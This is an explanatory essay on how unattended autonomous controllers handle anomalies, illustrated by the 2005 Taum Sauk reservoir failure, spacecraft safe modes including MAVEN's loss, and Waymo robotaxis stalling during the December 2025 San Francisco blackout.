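# How autonomous controllers should handle anomalies when no human is present

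## Four responses to an anomaly when nobody is on site

An autonomous controller is a device, usually software connected to sensors and to motors or valves, that runs a physical process without a person making each decision. Such controllers drive cars and mining trucks, fly spacecraft, and operate pumps, cooling plants and gas platforms, often with nobody on site. Each will eventually encounter an anomaly, meaning a condition that is outside its design or that it cannot distinguish from a dangerous one. It can then respond in four ways. It can halt, which means stopping the operation and keeping it stopped. It can degrade, which means continuing with less speed, output or capability, or under a simpler controller. It can continue as before. Or it can request approval from a person elsewhere and wait. A fallback is whatever a system switches to when its normal behaviour is no longer trustworthy.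 Any of the four responses can do harm, and the least harmful one depends on the machine.

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri, for example, pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir, in winter mostly at night, and lets it run back down through turbines when the grid needs power. In 2005 the reservoir had no spillway, and operators at another dam started and stopped the pumps over a microwave link. An industrial computer was meant to stop the pumps automatically if the water came too near the top, with electrical probes as backup.

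*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) reconstructed the failure for the US energy regulator. The pressure gauges that measured the water level hung inside a plastic pipe. Installers had not anchored the pipe to the reservoir wall, because bolts would have pierced a new liner. The pipe bent, the gauges rose with it, and their readings were too low. On the morning of 13 December, a separate gauge in the power plant showed the water 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir gauges did. The pumps ran again that night. At 5:15 the next morning, the remote operator switched off the last pump when the display showed an elevation of 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic cut-off at 1,594. The real level was probably about four feet higher, above the lowest part of the wall. The embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied through a state park and campground in about 25 minutes.

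Suppose that on the 13th the controller had compared the two readings and treated the gap as an anomaly. It could have halted by leaving the pumps off. Water already in the reservoir stays there, so the consequences would have been some lost generation and a trip up the hill to inspect the gauges.

The controller could have degraded by running one pump instead of two and stopping well short of the usual level. AmerenUE, the plant's owner, had already done something similar by hand in October, when staff saw that the pipe had shifted and lowered the automatic cut-off by two feet. By December the gauges were off by four feet. Lowering the cut-off another two feet would probably have kept the water below the top of the wall, but nobody knew how large the error was. A weakness of degrading is that somebody often has to estimate how bad the fault is before deciding how far to back off.

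The plant's response was to continue. Waiting for approval is harder to define, because the pumps have to be either on or off in the meantime. Waiting amounts to a halt that a person can end if the pumps are off, or to continuing until somebody answers if they are on.

### Three ways for people to be absent

"No human present" can mean that nobody is on site to look at the water or turn a valve by hand. It can also mean that nobody is watching the readings, whether or not they appear on a screen, or that nobody can answer before the harm occurs.

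A plant can be empty without the other two being true. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), a guide that ten US states and Ontario drew up for reviewing water-plant designs, sets conditions for running a surface-water treatment plant unattended. A certified operator must be on standby at all times, able to control the plant remotely and reach it within a reasonable time, and one must visit at least once a day.

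Taum Sauk flooded even though a person who could stop a pump at once was watching. The operators' displays showed an average of readings from the same faulty gauges that controlled the automatic cut-off. When Hendron and colleagues asked the control-room operators whether they had ever seen anything odd on their graphs of the water level, all but one said no. On 27 September, by contrast, two members of staff drove up to the reservoir, noticed wet patches on the wall, climbed onto their vehicle to look over it, and found the water within four inches of the top. A remote operator adds judgement and authority, but has no independent view of the site unless the designers provide one.

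The role of remote staff is also limited. In the driverless-vehicle industry, remote assistance means advice or approval from a person elsewhere who does not drive or operate the machine directly. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary, BSI (2023), expressly excludes from it driving, the fallback and "any immediate safety critical interventions". A remote assistant can give a stopped car a new goal or task but does not brake for a pedestrian. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, describes the same division of labour, in which a vehicle that meets a situation beyond its design can request guidance from a person who has no direct control over it. The machine therefore has to handle the first seconds of an anomaly itself, however many people are on call, as well as any period when its link to the operator has failed.

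Deferral means handing a decision to someone else, usually because the system's uncertainty has passed a threshold. The University of York's *Defining safe system response to changes*, part of a body of guidance on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, points out that returning control to an operator may be the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others. For example, it is unsafe for a car to hand over control at speed to someone who has not been following the road.

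Deferral also needs a timeout default, which is what the system does if no answer comes within a set time. If designers don't specify one, the default is, in effect, to keep doing whatever the machine was doing when it sent the request.

### Safe states and kinds of fault tolerance

Halting works well when the machine has a safe state to halt in. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". For an unattended machine, the risk also has to stay acceptable for as long as help may take to arrive.

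Engineers writing about automated vehicles frequently used "fail-safe" and "fail-operational", often without defining them, and the existing definitions overlapped. Their paper addresses this confusion with a taxonomy that classifies a system's behaviour by two measures, operability and available performance. Let *f* be the combination of faults present at a given moment. The operability *o(f)* equals 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performing its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped performing it, and −1 otherwise. The available performance *p*ₐ*(f)* is compared with the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ, which is the performance engineers expect from a fault-free system.

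| Regime | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | Electronic steering with two motors, where one fails and the other can supply all the torque the car needs |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ | A combustion engine in "limp home" mode, which continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | A single steering motor that drops to zero torque after a fault |
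| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The Taum Sauk pumps with gauges reading four feet low |

In the steering example that Stolte and colleagues work through in detail, the right label depends on which part of the system it describes. The failed motor itself is fail-safe. The steering system is fail-operational if the surviving motor is strong enough, and fail-degraded if that motor is weaker but still adequate for safe driving. Each label also holds only for the stated faults. A single combination of faults that the designers did not cover is enough to make "fail-safe" false for the whole system.

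The taxonomy depends on a sufficient specification and a complete account of the technology's limits, but an anomaly is very often something the specification left out. A controller that halts is aiming for the fail-safe row of the table, and one that continues assumes it is in the fail-operational row. Either may lack the information to tell whether it is right. Waiting has no row of its own because a waiting machine is always carrying out one of the other three responses.

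### Why "stopped" does not mean "safe"

Whether a stopped machine is safe depends on what surrounds it and on what was relying on it. When a water treatment plant shuts down, people keep using water, so the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board requires an unattended plant to keep enough treated water in storage to meet demand and disinfection requirements during a shutdown. The halted plant is in a safe state only until the stored water runs low.

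For driverless vehicles, the corresponding term is minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or automated system brings the vehicle to when the trip cannot continue, to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. The right form varies, and Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European glossary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor it uses to see ahead, might stop immediately.

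"Minimal" is a relative term, so Stolte and colleagues conclude that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. It is the condition that the vehicle's built-in mechanisms produce, and its risk may be higher than anyone would accept. Other road users have to steer around the stopped vehicle. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the dispute over whether a stop in a live traffic lane even qualifies as a minimal risk condition.

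Software can blur the distinction too. Autoware's *Fail-safe*, a documentation page for an open-source driving system, lists three fallback manoeuvres: a comfortable stop, a pull-over to the side of the road, and an emergency stop with as much braking as possible. If a comfortable stop or a pull-over fails, the software can escalate to the emergency stop, but it does not switch from an emergency stop to either of the others. The status codes include one for a fallback that fails and leaves the vehicle "still in an unsafe condition". The standard launch configuration switches the pull-over off, so the vehicle can only stop without moving to the roadside. The documentation still describes a vehicle that has completed its manoeuvre as being in a safe condition, which could be badly wrong on a fast road.

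Regulators have faced the same problem. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required a report when a vehicle failed to reach a "mitigated risk condition". In *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, the vehicle-engineering society SAE noted that the text required no report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place. Records kept on that basis would count some dangerous stops as successes.

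### Questions to put to every case

Five questions separate the cases in which halting is the obvious answer from those in which it is a mistake:

1. Is there a safe state, and how long does it stay safe?
2. How fast does harm arrive?
3. How fast can a person answer, and with what information?
4. How far can one trust the detector that raised the alarm?
5. Who may restart the machine?

The second and third responses belong together because their order matters. Near the top of the Taum Sauk reservoir, one pump raised the water by a foot every fifteen minutes. The planned cut-off was three feet below the lowest part of the wall, so an operator who learned at the cut-off that the pump was still running would have had about 45 minutes, which is plenty of time for a phone call. A car in traffic may have a second or two, which is too short for any remote approval system to work.

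The fourth question is easy to neglect because an oversensitive detector causes trouble far more often than an insensitive one. People who suffer many false trips (automatic shutdowns when there is no real danger) tend to make the detector less sensitive. Changes at Taum Sauk reduced protection, though each looks reasonable as a way to stop a nuisance. The backup probes originally stopped the pumps if water touched either of them. In December 2004, about a month after the probes were installed, engineers changed the logic so that both had to stay wet for sixty seconds. According to an internal email, staff had chosen the probes' height so that ordinary waves "wouldn't cause nuisance trips". Hendron and colleagues found that the upper probe was higher than the lowest section of the wall, so water spilled out of the reservoir before it could reach the probe. In September staff had also found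 that one of the three main gauges was reading a foot away from the others and had dropped it from the average, which left two gauges in the same drifting pipe.

The water standards deal with part of this by sorting alarms beforehand. A major alarm must shut the plant down automatically, while on a minor one the control system adjusts the process and carries on. On the fifth question, the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board prohibits a plant from restarting itself after a major alarm shuts it down. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* likewise accepts automatic shutdown of a treatment process "provided restart procedures are manual". This is probably because shutting down doesn't remove the cause of the alarm. If the river is still full of mud when the plant restarts itself, poorly treated water goes into the mains with nobody there to notice. Illinois does allow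 automatic startup at plants that treat only groundwater in processes closed to contamination.

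## Spacecraft that shut down to a safe mode and wait for Earth

Planetary spacecraft mostly follow the rule that Illinois applies to water treatment, which lets a machine shut itself down but requires people to restart it. In safe mode, a spacecraft switches off nonessential systems and waits for instructions from Earth. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, give the usual definition of safe mode as a state in which the spacecraft holds an orientation where it gains more power than it uses, keeps a stable temperature and can receive commands. A spacecraft that is coasting or already in orbit can often stay in this state for weeks or months. This is a better safe state than almost any machine on Earth has, because the spacecraft needs no engine to remain on its path and has no traffic behind it.

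### From the trigger to the recovery command

Onboard software compares voltages, temperatures, orientation and other readings with limits that engineers set in advance. Some faults have a specific remedy, such as switching to a spare part. *Rebooting Resembles February Event* (2009), a status report on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes safe mode as the programmed precaution for a condition that has no more specific response.

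Safe mode has various triggers. The same orbiter entered it in February 2018 after sensing an unexpectedly low battery voltage, according to JPL's *Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Mission Status Report* (2018). Another orbiter, Mars Odyssey, entered it in December 2016 because its computer had no reliable reading of its orientation relative to Earth and the Sun, according to Design World's *Orbiter Recovering From Precautionary Pause In Activity* (2016). Encyclopedia.pub also lists the failure to receive any command within a set time, so a broken radio link can trigger safe mode by itself. Cosmic rays can create false signals in the electronics, so some safe-mode entries are false alarms. Engineers can tolerate a fair number of these because a needless halt usually loses only a few days of observations.

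In safe mode, the spacecraft cuts power to its instruments and other non-essential equipment, often including propulsion. If it has lost control of its orientation, it has to regain control early, because it runs on batteries while its solar panels face the wrong way. It then turns the panels towards the Sun. It typically listens for commands on a low-gain antenna, because a high-gain dish has to point accurately at Earth. The low-gain antenna has a much lower data rate than the dish, but it can receive a short command from a wide range of directions.

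Once a spacecraft is in safe mode, flight controllers download engineering data, look for the cause and bring equipment back one piece at a time. On Odyssey, resetting a motion sensor and its circuit card restored the orientation reading on the day of the fault, but the team did not expect scientific work to resume until the following week. In 2018, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter left safe mode after eight days, and its team planned to spend several more days returning it to full service.

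### Why the spacecraft acts before asking

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, and about four and a half hours from Pluto, and the reply takes just as long. The wait is often much longer because NASA's large antennas serve many missions, so nobody may be listening when a spacecraft sends a signal. Pujari and colleagues assume one four-hour session every three days for an orbiter on its way to Mars. A spacecraft that had to wait for approval before changing anything would continue with the fault in the meantime, perhaps with its solar panels turned away from the Sun and a battery that lasts for hours.

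A fault may also prevent the spacecraft from requesting approval to halt, for instance if it has lost its orientation and cannot aim its dish at Earth. The spacecraft therefore halts first and reports afterwards, and it needs approval from the ground only to resume normal operation.

NASA's *HR-39* also requires crewed spacecraft to be able to make themselves safe with no link to Earth and no action by the crew, who may be incapacitated. But they can switch off much less than a robotic probe can, because the functions that keep the crew alive have to continue.

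### How often it happens and how long it lasts

In 2018 Travis Imken and colleagues at JPL published the first statistical analysis of safe mode on interplanetary spacecraft. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018), a master's report at Georgia Tech, describes their database and extends the analysis. The database holds 240 entries from 21 spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. Imken's team gathered the entries from JPL, two other NASA centres and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), and recorded when each event happened, its root cause and how the recovery went. Missing records and exclusions left about 180 usable intervals between events and about 120 recovery times.

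The database sorts causes into environment, hardware, software, operations and unknown. A cause can remain unknown even after several events. After three unexplained anomalies on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, engineers programmed it to record engineering data more often. It then went into safe mode again, and JPL's *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again* (2009) reports that they hoped the extra data would reveal the trigger. Pujari found that the intervals in the "unknown" category fit two overlapping patterns better than one, with many intervals under about 100 days and others as long as about 700, so the category probably includes at least two kinds of problem.

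Both studies describe the data with Weibull distributions, which engineers often use for times to failure. In a Weibull distribution, the probability that an event has happened by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β]

The scale, θ, stretches or compresses the curve in time. By the time t reaches θ, about 63% of events have happened. The shape, β, determines how the chance of an event changes as time passes. If β is below 1, an event becomes less likely per day the longer one has waited. If β is above 1, it becomes more likely, and at exactly 1 the chance stays constant. Pujari and colleagues fitted these values, from which the means and medians follow:

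| Quantity | Shape β | Scale θ | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from one safe-mode event to the next | 0.87 | 228 days | 245 days | 149 days |
| Time to recover | 1.14 | 59 hours | 56 hours | 43 hours |

A typical interplanetary spacecraft enters safe mode about every eight months. It has an 80% chance of doing so again within 400 days, and about 71% of recoveries take three days or less.

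A shape parameter below 1 implies that the risk of another event is highest soon after the last one. With these parameters, the daily chance is about 0.58% after ten days and 0.39% after 200. Some real events do cluster. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had four in 2009, and engineers who analysed them found that it was vulnerable to the effects of further ones. JPL's *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold* (2009) describes how they kept its instruments idle while developing more protection.

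But the decline could also come from pooling the missions. If some spacecraft are more fault-prone than others, they supply most of the short intervals and the reliable ones supply most of the long ones. The combined curve then shows a falling risk even if each spacecraft's risk is constant. Pujari treats all the events as one population, and considers the evidence for a falling risk inconclusive because a more flexible curve doesn't show it.

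The fit probably also overstates how often spacecraft enter safe mode, because it includes only completed intervals and so leaves out the event-free time between a spacecraft's last event and the end of its mission.

Pujari and colleagues found that a mixture of two curves fits recovery times better than a single curve. About 95% of recoveries follow a curve with a scale of 52 hours, and the other 5% cluster around nine days. The position of that second cluster is uncertain because it is based on about six of the 120 records.

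The Georgia Tech studies estimated the full length of an outage by simulating a million six-year missions of a proposed Mars orbiter. They added two periods to the recovery time: a delay of up to three days before a ground session reveals the problem, and twelve hours to restore normal operations. On those assumptions, an average outage lasts a little over four days. A signal's trip to Mars and back takes less than an hour of that, so more frequent listening and faster diagnosis would shorten the outage far more than a shorter distance would. When the simulation used the single Weibull curves, the orbiter lost no more than about 82 days, or 3.7% of the mission, in 99.7% of the simulated missions.

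Halts disrupt spacecraft with electric engines more than other spacecraft. These engines are efficient but weak, so they may have to run for weeks or months at a time, and safe mode usually turns them off. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post by a researcher in the field, simulates a one-year flight to Venus in which the engine is meant to run throughout. The most likely outcome was one interruption, and two were more likely than none. In 2014, radiation disabled the Dawn probe's ion engine and put the spacecraft into safe mode for about a week. This delayed its arrival at Ceres by a month, according to *Chandra in safe mode*, from the space news digest Behind the Black.

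*MASTO* (2026), a paper on planning trajectories that can absorb interruptions in thrust, defines the missed thrust recovery margin as the longest outage from which a spacecraft can still recover and reach its target. If a spacecraft that needs its engine stays in safe mode longer than this, it can miss its target even if its hardware is healthy. Mission designers can widen the margin by scheduling periods of coasting or by planning to run the engine for less of the time, though both can be more cautious than the mission needs.

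### Orbit insertions and flybys

Some manoeuvres leave almost no time to recover from a fault. Cassini reached Saturn on 1 July 2004 and had to fire its main engine for about 96 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If a fault had stopped the engine and left the spacecraft waiting for Earth, Cassini would have flown past Saturn. A signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers did not learn that the engine had started until the burn was nearly over.

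Engineers handle such moments with a critical sequence, a block of commands that the on-board software must complete despite faults, instead of stopping and waiting as it normally would. Cassini carried a second main engine, and its software could switch to that engine and finish the burn without waiting for a command from Earth. In the terms of Stolte and colleagues, Cassini was designed to be fail-safe for most of its voyage and fail-operational for the burn.

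On 4 July 2015, ten days before the Pluto flyby, the main computer on APL's New Horizons probe overloaded while compressing stored images and writing the flyby commands to memory. The on-board autopilot switched to the backup computer, put the spacecraft into safe mode and re-established contact with Earth. Each exchange with the ground took about nine hours, and controllers had the probe back on its science plan by 7 July.

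New Horizons then went into encounter mode for the days around closest approach. In that mode it would have responded to a similar fault by recovering on board and resuming its scheduled observations without waiting for Earth. A three-day halt at the start of July lost a small part of the planned science, but on 14 July it would have meant missing the close-up view of Pluto, because the probe could not turn round for a second attempt.

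A spacecraft with safe mode suspended keeps operating after a fault that nobody on the ground has diagnosed. A second fault, or a wrong automatic repair, could destroy it. Designers accept that risk for the hours or days when stopping would defeat most of the mission's purpose, then re-enable safe mode.

Jones and colleagues explain in an APL article on how the Parker Solar Probe manages faults that the spacecraft cannot contact the ground during many of its close passes by the Sun, so it has to detect and correct pointing errors and computer glitches by itself. A pointing error is especially dangerous during these passes because the probe must keep its heat shield between its instruments and the Sun. Shutting down and waiting for a diagnosis from Earth would not protect it unless the software had already corrected the pointing.

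### MAVEN's recovery in 2022 and loss in 2025

Safe mode also works only if the spacecraft can reach the conditions that make it safe. MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that began studying the Martian atmosphere in 2014, did so in 2022. *NASA's MAVEN spacecraft resumes science and operations, exits safe mode* (Reed, 2022) describes how controllers lost contact on 22 February after they turned one of its two inertial measurement units off and on again for routine maintenance. These units measure the spacecraft's rotation rate, which the computer needs to work out its orientation.

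MAVEN's computer could not get an orientation from either unit. Rebooting did not help, so as a last resort the spacecraft switched to its backup computer, which got accurate readings from the second unit. By then the on-board software had been trying to fix the problem for about 78 minutes. MAVEN went into safe mode and waited for Earth.

That gave people time for a repair the spacecraft could not have made itself. The second unit was close to the end of its life, so engineers at Lockheed Martin, which built MAVEN, hurried to complete software for navigating by the stars alone. They had planned to introduce it in October but sent it to MAVEN on 19 April, and the spacecraft returned to normal work on 28 May.

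MAVEN's interruption had lasted 95 days. In Pujari's simulations, the longest single outage under any model was about 40 days, which suggests that the fitted curves understate the chance of a very long recovery. The new software was useful again a year later, when trouble with an inertial unit put MAVEN into safe mode on 16 February 2023. NASA reported that the spacecraft came out of safe mode the next day, navigating by the stars.

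On 6 December 2025 MAVEN passed behind Mars with all its systems apparently working normally, but controllers heard nothing when it should have reappeared. By January NASA considered recovery very unlikely, according to *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?* (Stahl, 2026). NASA declared the mission over in June 2026.

Partial data from recorded radio signals showed that MAVEN had come out from behind Mars in safe mode but rotating unusually fast. NASA took this as a sign that something had disturbed the spacecraft's orbit. *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.'*, a Space.com article, puts the rotation at about 2.7 turns a minute; MAVEN does not rotate in normal operation. The review board concluded that the rotation had drained the batteries, probably over several hours, and that the radio had then lost power. Controllers tried for months to restore contact, including by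 sending commands to reboot the computers, but got no reply.

MAVEN had therefore entered the right mode but was still not in a safe state, because its unplanned rotation left it unable to keep its batteries charged. Once the radio lost power, nobody on Earth could help. In 2022 the on-board software found a working sensor while there was still enough power to use it, and the ground team then had three months to work on the problem. In 2025 the team had a few hours and no usable signal.

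The board was still investigating the root cause in June 2026, and NASA expected its final report later that year. Without knowing the cause, engineers cannot tell whether a better automatic response would have stopped the spin or whether the damage was beyond what software could correct.

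## Robotaxis waiting for remote approval in the San Francisco blackout of 2025

Unlike a spacecraft in safe mode, a car that stops at an intersection to wait for remote approval blocks traffic within seconds. On 20 December 2025, many driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this at the same time in San Francisco. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and many traffic lights went dark.

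### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of what went wrong in a filing on 30 January, after the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid robotaxi rides in the state, asked for an explanation. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the blacked-out area. Some traffic signals were out as early as noon, and for the first few hours the cars crossed dark intersections without notable trouble. At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling some cars back to their depot because its facilities were losing power.

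At about 5 PM, the cars began requesting remote help far more often than usual, and answers took longer to arrive. Some cars waited at dark traffic signals until they got an answer. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

Over those eleven hours the fleet logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The Commission defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car manually. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a local broadcaster's report on a City Hall hearing in March, gives Waymo's count of these retrievals as 62.

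Waymo cautions that not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals. Some may have been caused by heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or a stationary vehicle in front. The figure also counts stops, and at most 829 robotaxis were in the area, so KQED's report of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis was too high. The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the stops lasted, because a stop counts as having resolved itself even if the car blocked a junction for half an hour before driving on. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

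Waymo reported in a blog post the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Dividing the number of stops by the number of crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops had nothing to do with signals and some crossings may have followed a long stop.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 PM encountered a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. A fire crew heading to a burning building found another disabled Waymo in its path. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one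 of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. SFMTA thinks its records undercount the problem because staff were busy with the emergency, but it acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

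Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending service prevents new trips but does not remove cars already stopped in an intersection. Cars returning to the depot also have to cross intersections with dark signals, and may send a request for help at any of them.

### Why cars that could cross stopped to ask

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed and waits for the reply. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

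The wait for remote approval is normally very short. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants, and his office published the replies in a single file that opens with Aurora's (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo replied that its assistants answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars.

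That ratio can work as long as cars request help rarely and for unrelated reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in any minute. The assistants receive about eight requests a minute, and the number will almost never exceed 20 by chance. A team that can answer 40 a minute would seem to have more staff than it needs. But a blackout raises the chance of a request for every car in the area at once. If that chance rises from 1% to a little over 6%, the same cars make about 50 requests a minute and the team falls behind.

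Adding cars makes the volume of unrelated requests more predictable, because individual variations average out. Requests with a shared cause don't average out, and the surge they create grows with the fleet. A confirmation rule that adds almost no burden with a few dozen cars can therefore become unworkable with several hundred.

The cars' default behaviour when a request went unanswered made this worse. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses contact with the assistants can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In the January filing, by contrast, a car with a working link and a busy assistant waits until someone deals with its request. Losing contact completely could therefore have led to a better response than a slow answer did. Aurora's trucks are supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, whenever an assistant does not respond,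 whatever the reason. That rule would help less on a jammed city street, where there may be nowhere to pull over.

### A queue with more requests than answers

Nobody outside Waymo knows how many requests arrived that evening or how quickly the assistants worked through them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. The following example uses invented rates to show how a queue of requests behaves.

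Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. Ten more cars are left waiting every minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the suspension of service, the backlog is

(50 − 40) × 55 = 550 requests

A car that joins the queue at that point waits about 14 minutes (550 ÷ 40). Even with the assistants working at full speed, the delay grows by 15 seconds with every minute of overload, so after eight minutes a new request faces a two-minute wait, long enough to count as a stoppage event.

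A backlog also remains after the surge that caused it ends. Hiring enough people to answer 50 requests a minute would stop the queue from growing, but it would stay at 550 cars. If demand fell to 20 requests a minute at 5:55 PM, the team would still need nearly half an hour to clear the queue.

This simple version ignores that the fleet is finite and that a waiting car does not send another request. Let *N* be the number of cars in the area, *W* the number waiting, and *r* the average number of requests each moving car sends per minute. Requests then arrive at *r*(*N* − *W*) per minute, which falls as the queue grows.

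Take *N* = 829, which is too high because the 829 cars were probably not all in the area at once. Set *r* so that the fleet makes 50 requests a minute when every car is moving, or about one per car every 17 minutes. The number waiting after *t* minutes is approximately

*W*(*t*) = 166 × (1 − e^(−0.06*t*))

After 55 minutes, about 160 cars are waiting instead of 550, and the delay is four minutes instead of 14. The queue cannot exceed 166 cars, because at that point the remaining 663 generate exactly 40 requests a minute.

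The finite fleet limits the queue only because a fifth of the cars have stopped moving, many of them at intersections. The formula also omits effects that would lengthen the delay. A stalled car obstructs the vehicles behind it, including other robotaxis, which may then need help getting around it. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. The fourth car in such a group can't act on an answer until the first three have moved, and by then it may have to send another request.

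### Competing explanations for the delays

In the first days, Waymo did not explain why its cars had stood still for so long, and outside experts offered theories. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some suspected a loss of mobile phone service, which would have cut the cars off from their remote assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered both this explanation and the possibility that the assistants could reach the cars but the cars rejected their advice.

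Smith also suggested that Waymo managed its requests badly. He had seen robotaxi companies with inadequate systems for sorting and prioritizing requests and assigning them to staff. Such a system can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was struck by images of robotaxis blocking one another, because freeing them might require answering particular cars first. A company that treats each car as an independent case could easily get that order wrong.

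Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that he blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, the company could not cope with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having problems.

Waymo's later account fits an overload much better than a lost network. A car with no connection cannot send a request, so a widespread loss of service should have reduced requests, but Waymo reported a spike. Patchy coverage could still have slowed some exchanges. There is less evidence to decide between Koopman's explanation and Smith's, since too few assistants and a badly ordered queue would both produce slow answers. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a triage system for prioritising operational problems,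 which suggests that the queue's ordering was at least a weakness.

Koopman's point about timing is persuasive. At about 2:20 PM, nearly three hours before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Dispatchers began calling the hotline around 3 PM. In the first queue example, stopping the surge after ten minutes leaves 100 cars waiting, compared with 550 after 55 minutes.

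His distinction between management and software is less convincing. The cars apparently did what Waymo had designed them to do, but the design relied on prompt answers from remote staff. Waymo needed either enough spare staff to answer promptly during a blackout or cars that could do something better than wait when answers were delayed. Smith has argued separately that a car paused in a live lane should not count as having reached a minimal risk condition.

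### Waymo's fixes and the next shared cause

The January filing describes two technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about non-working signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests.

Probability suggests why that context would help. A car that sees no lit lamp has to judge whether the signal is off or its sensors have missed a light. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car misses a lit signal once in 10,000 times and that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is out. When the car sees no light, there is about a 9% chance that the signal is working, and if it is red the car should not cross. In an area where half the signals are out, the chance drops to about 0.01%. A human check is useful in the first situation but nearly useless in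 the second, particularly as assistants make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

Both changes are specific to dark traffic signals. Their likely effect on other events that could disturb many cars at once can be worked out from Waymo's description:

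| Shared cause | Alert for dark-signal requests | Marking a blackout region |
|---|---|---|
| Another large power cut | Gives earlier warning | Prevents many requests |
| Earthquake | Works if signals fail | Helps at dark signals but not with rubble or closed roads |
| Loss of the mobile network | Few or no requests get through to trigger it | Cars may not receive the update |
| Crowds and sudden road closures | Probably not triggered | No effect |
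| Police directing traffic by hand | Triggered only if signals are dark too | Could do harm if a car follows the four-way-stop rule and ignores the officer |

An alert for unusual numbers of requests of any kind would cover more of these cases, as would limiting the number of cars on the road according to how busy the assistants are. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, wrote to Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and will make fewer vehicles available or bring in more staff if necessary. This works whatever causes the extra requests, as long as the cars already on the road have somewhere to go.

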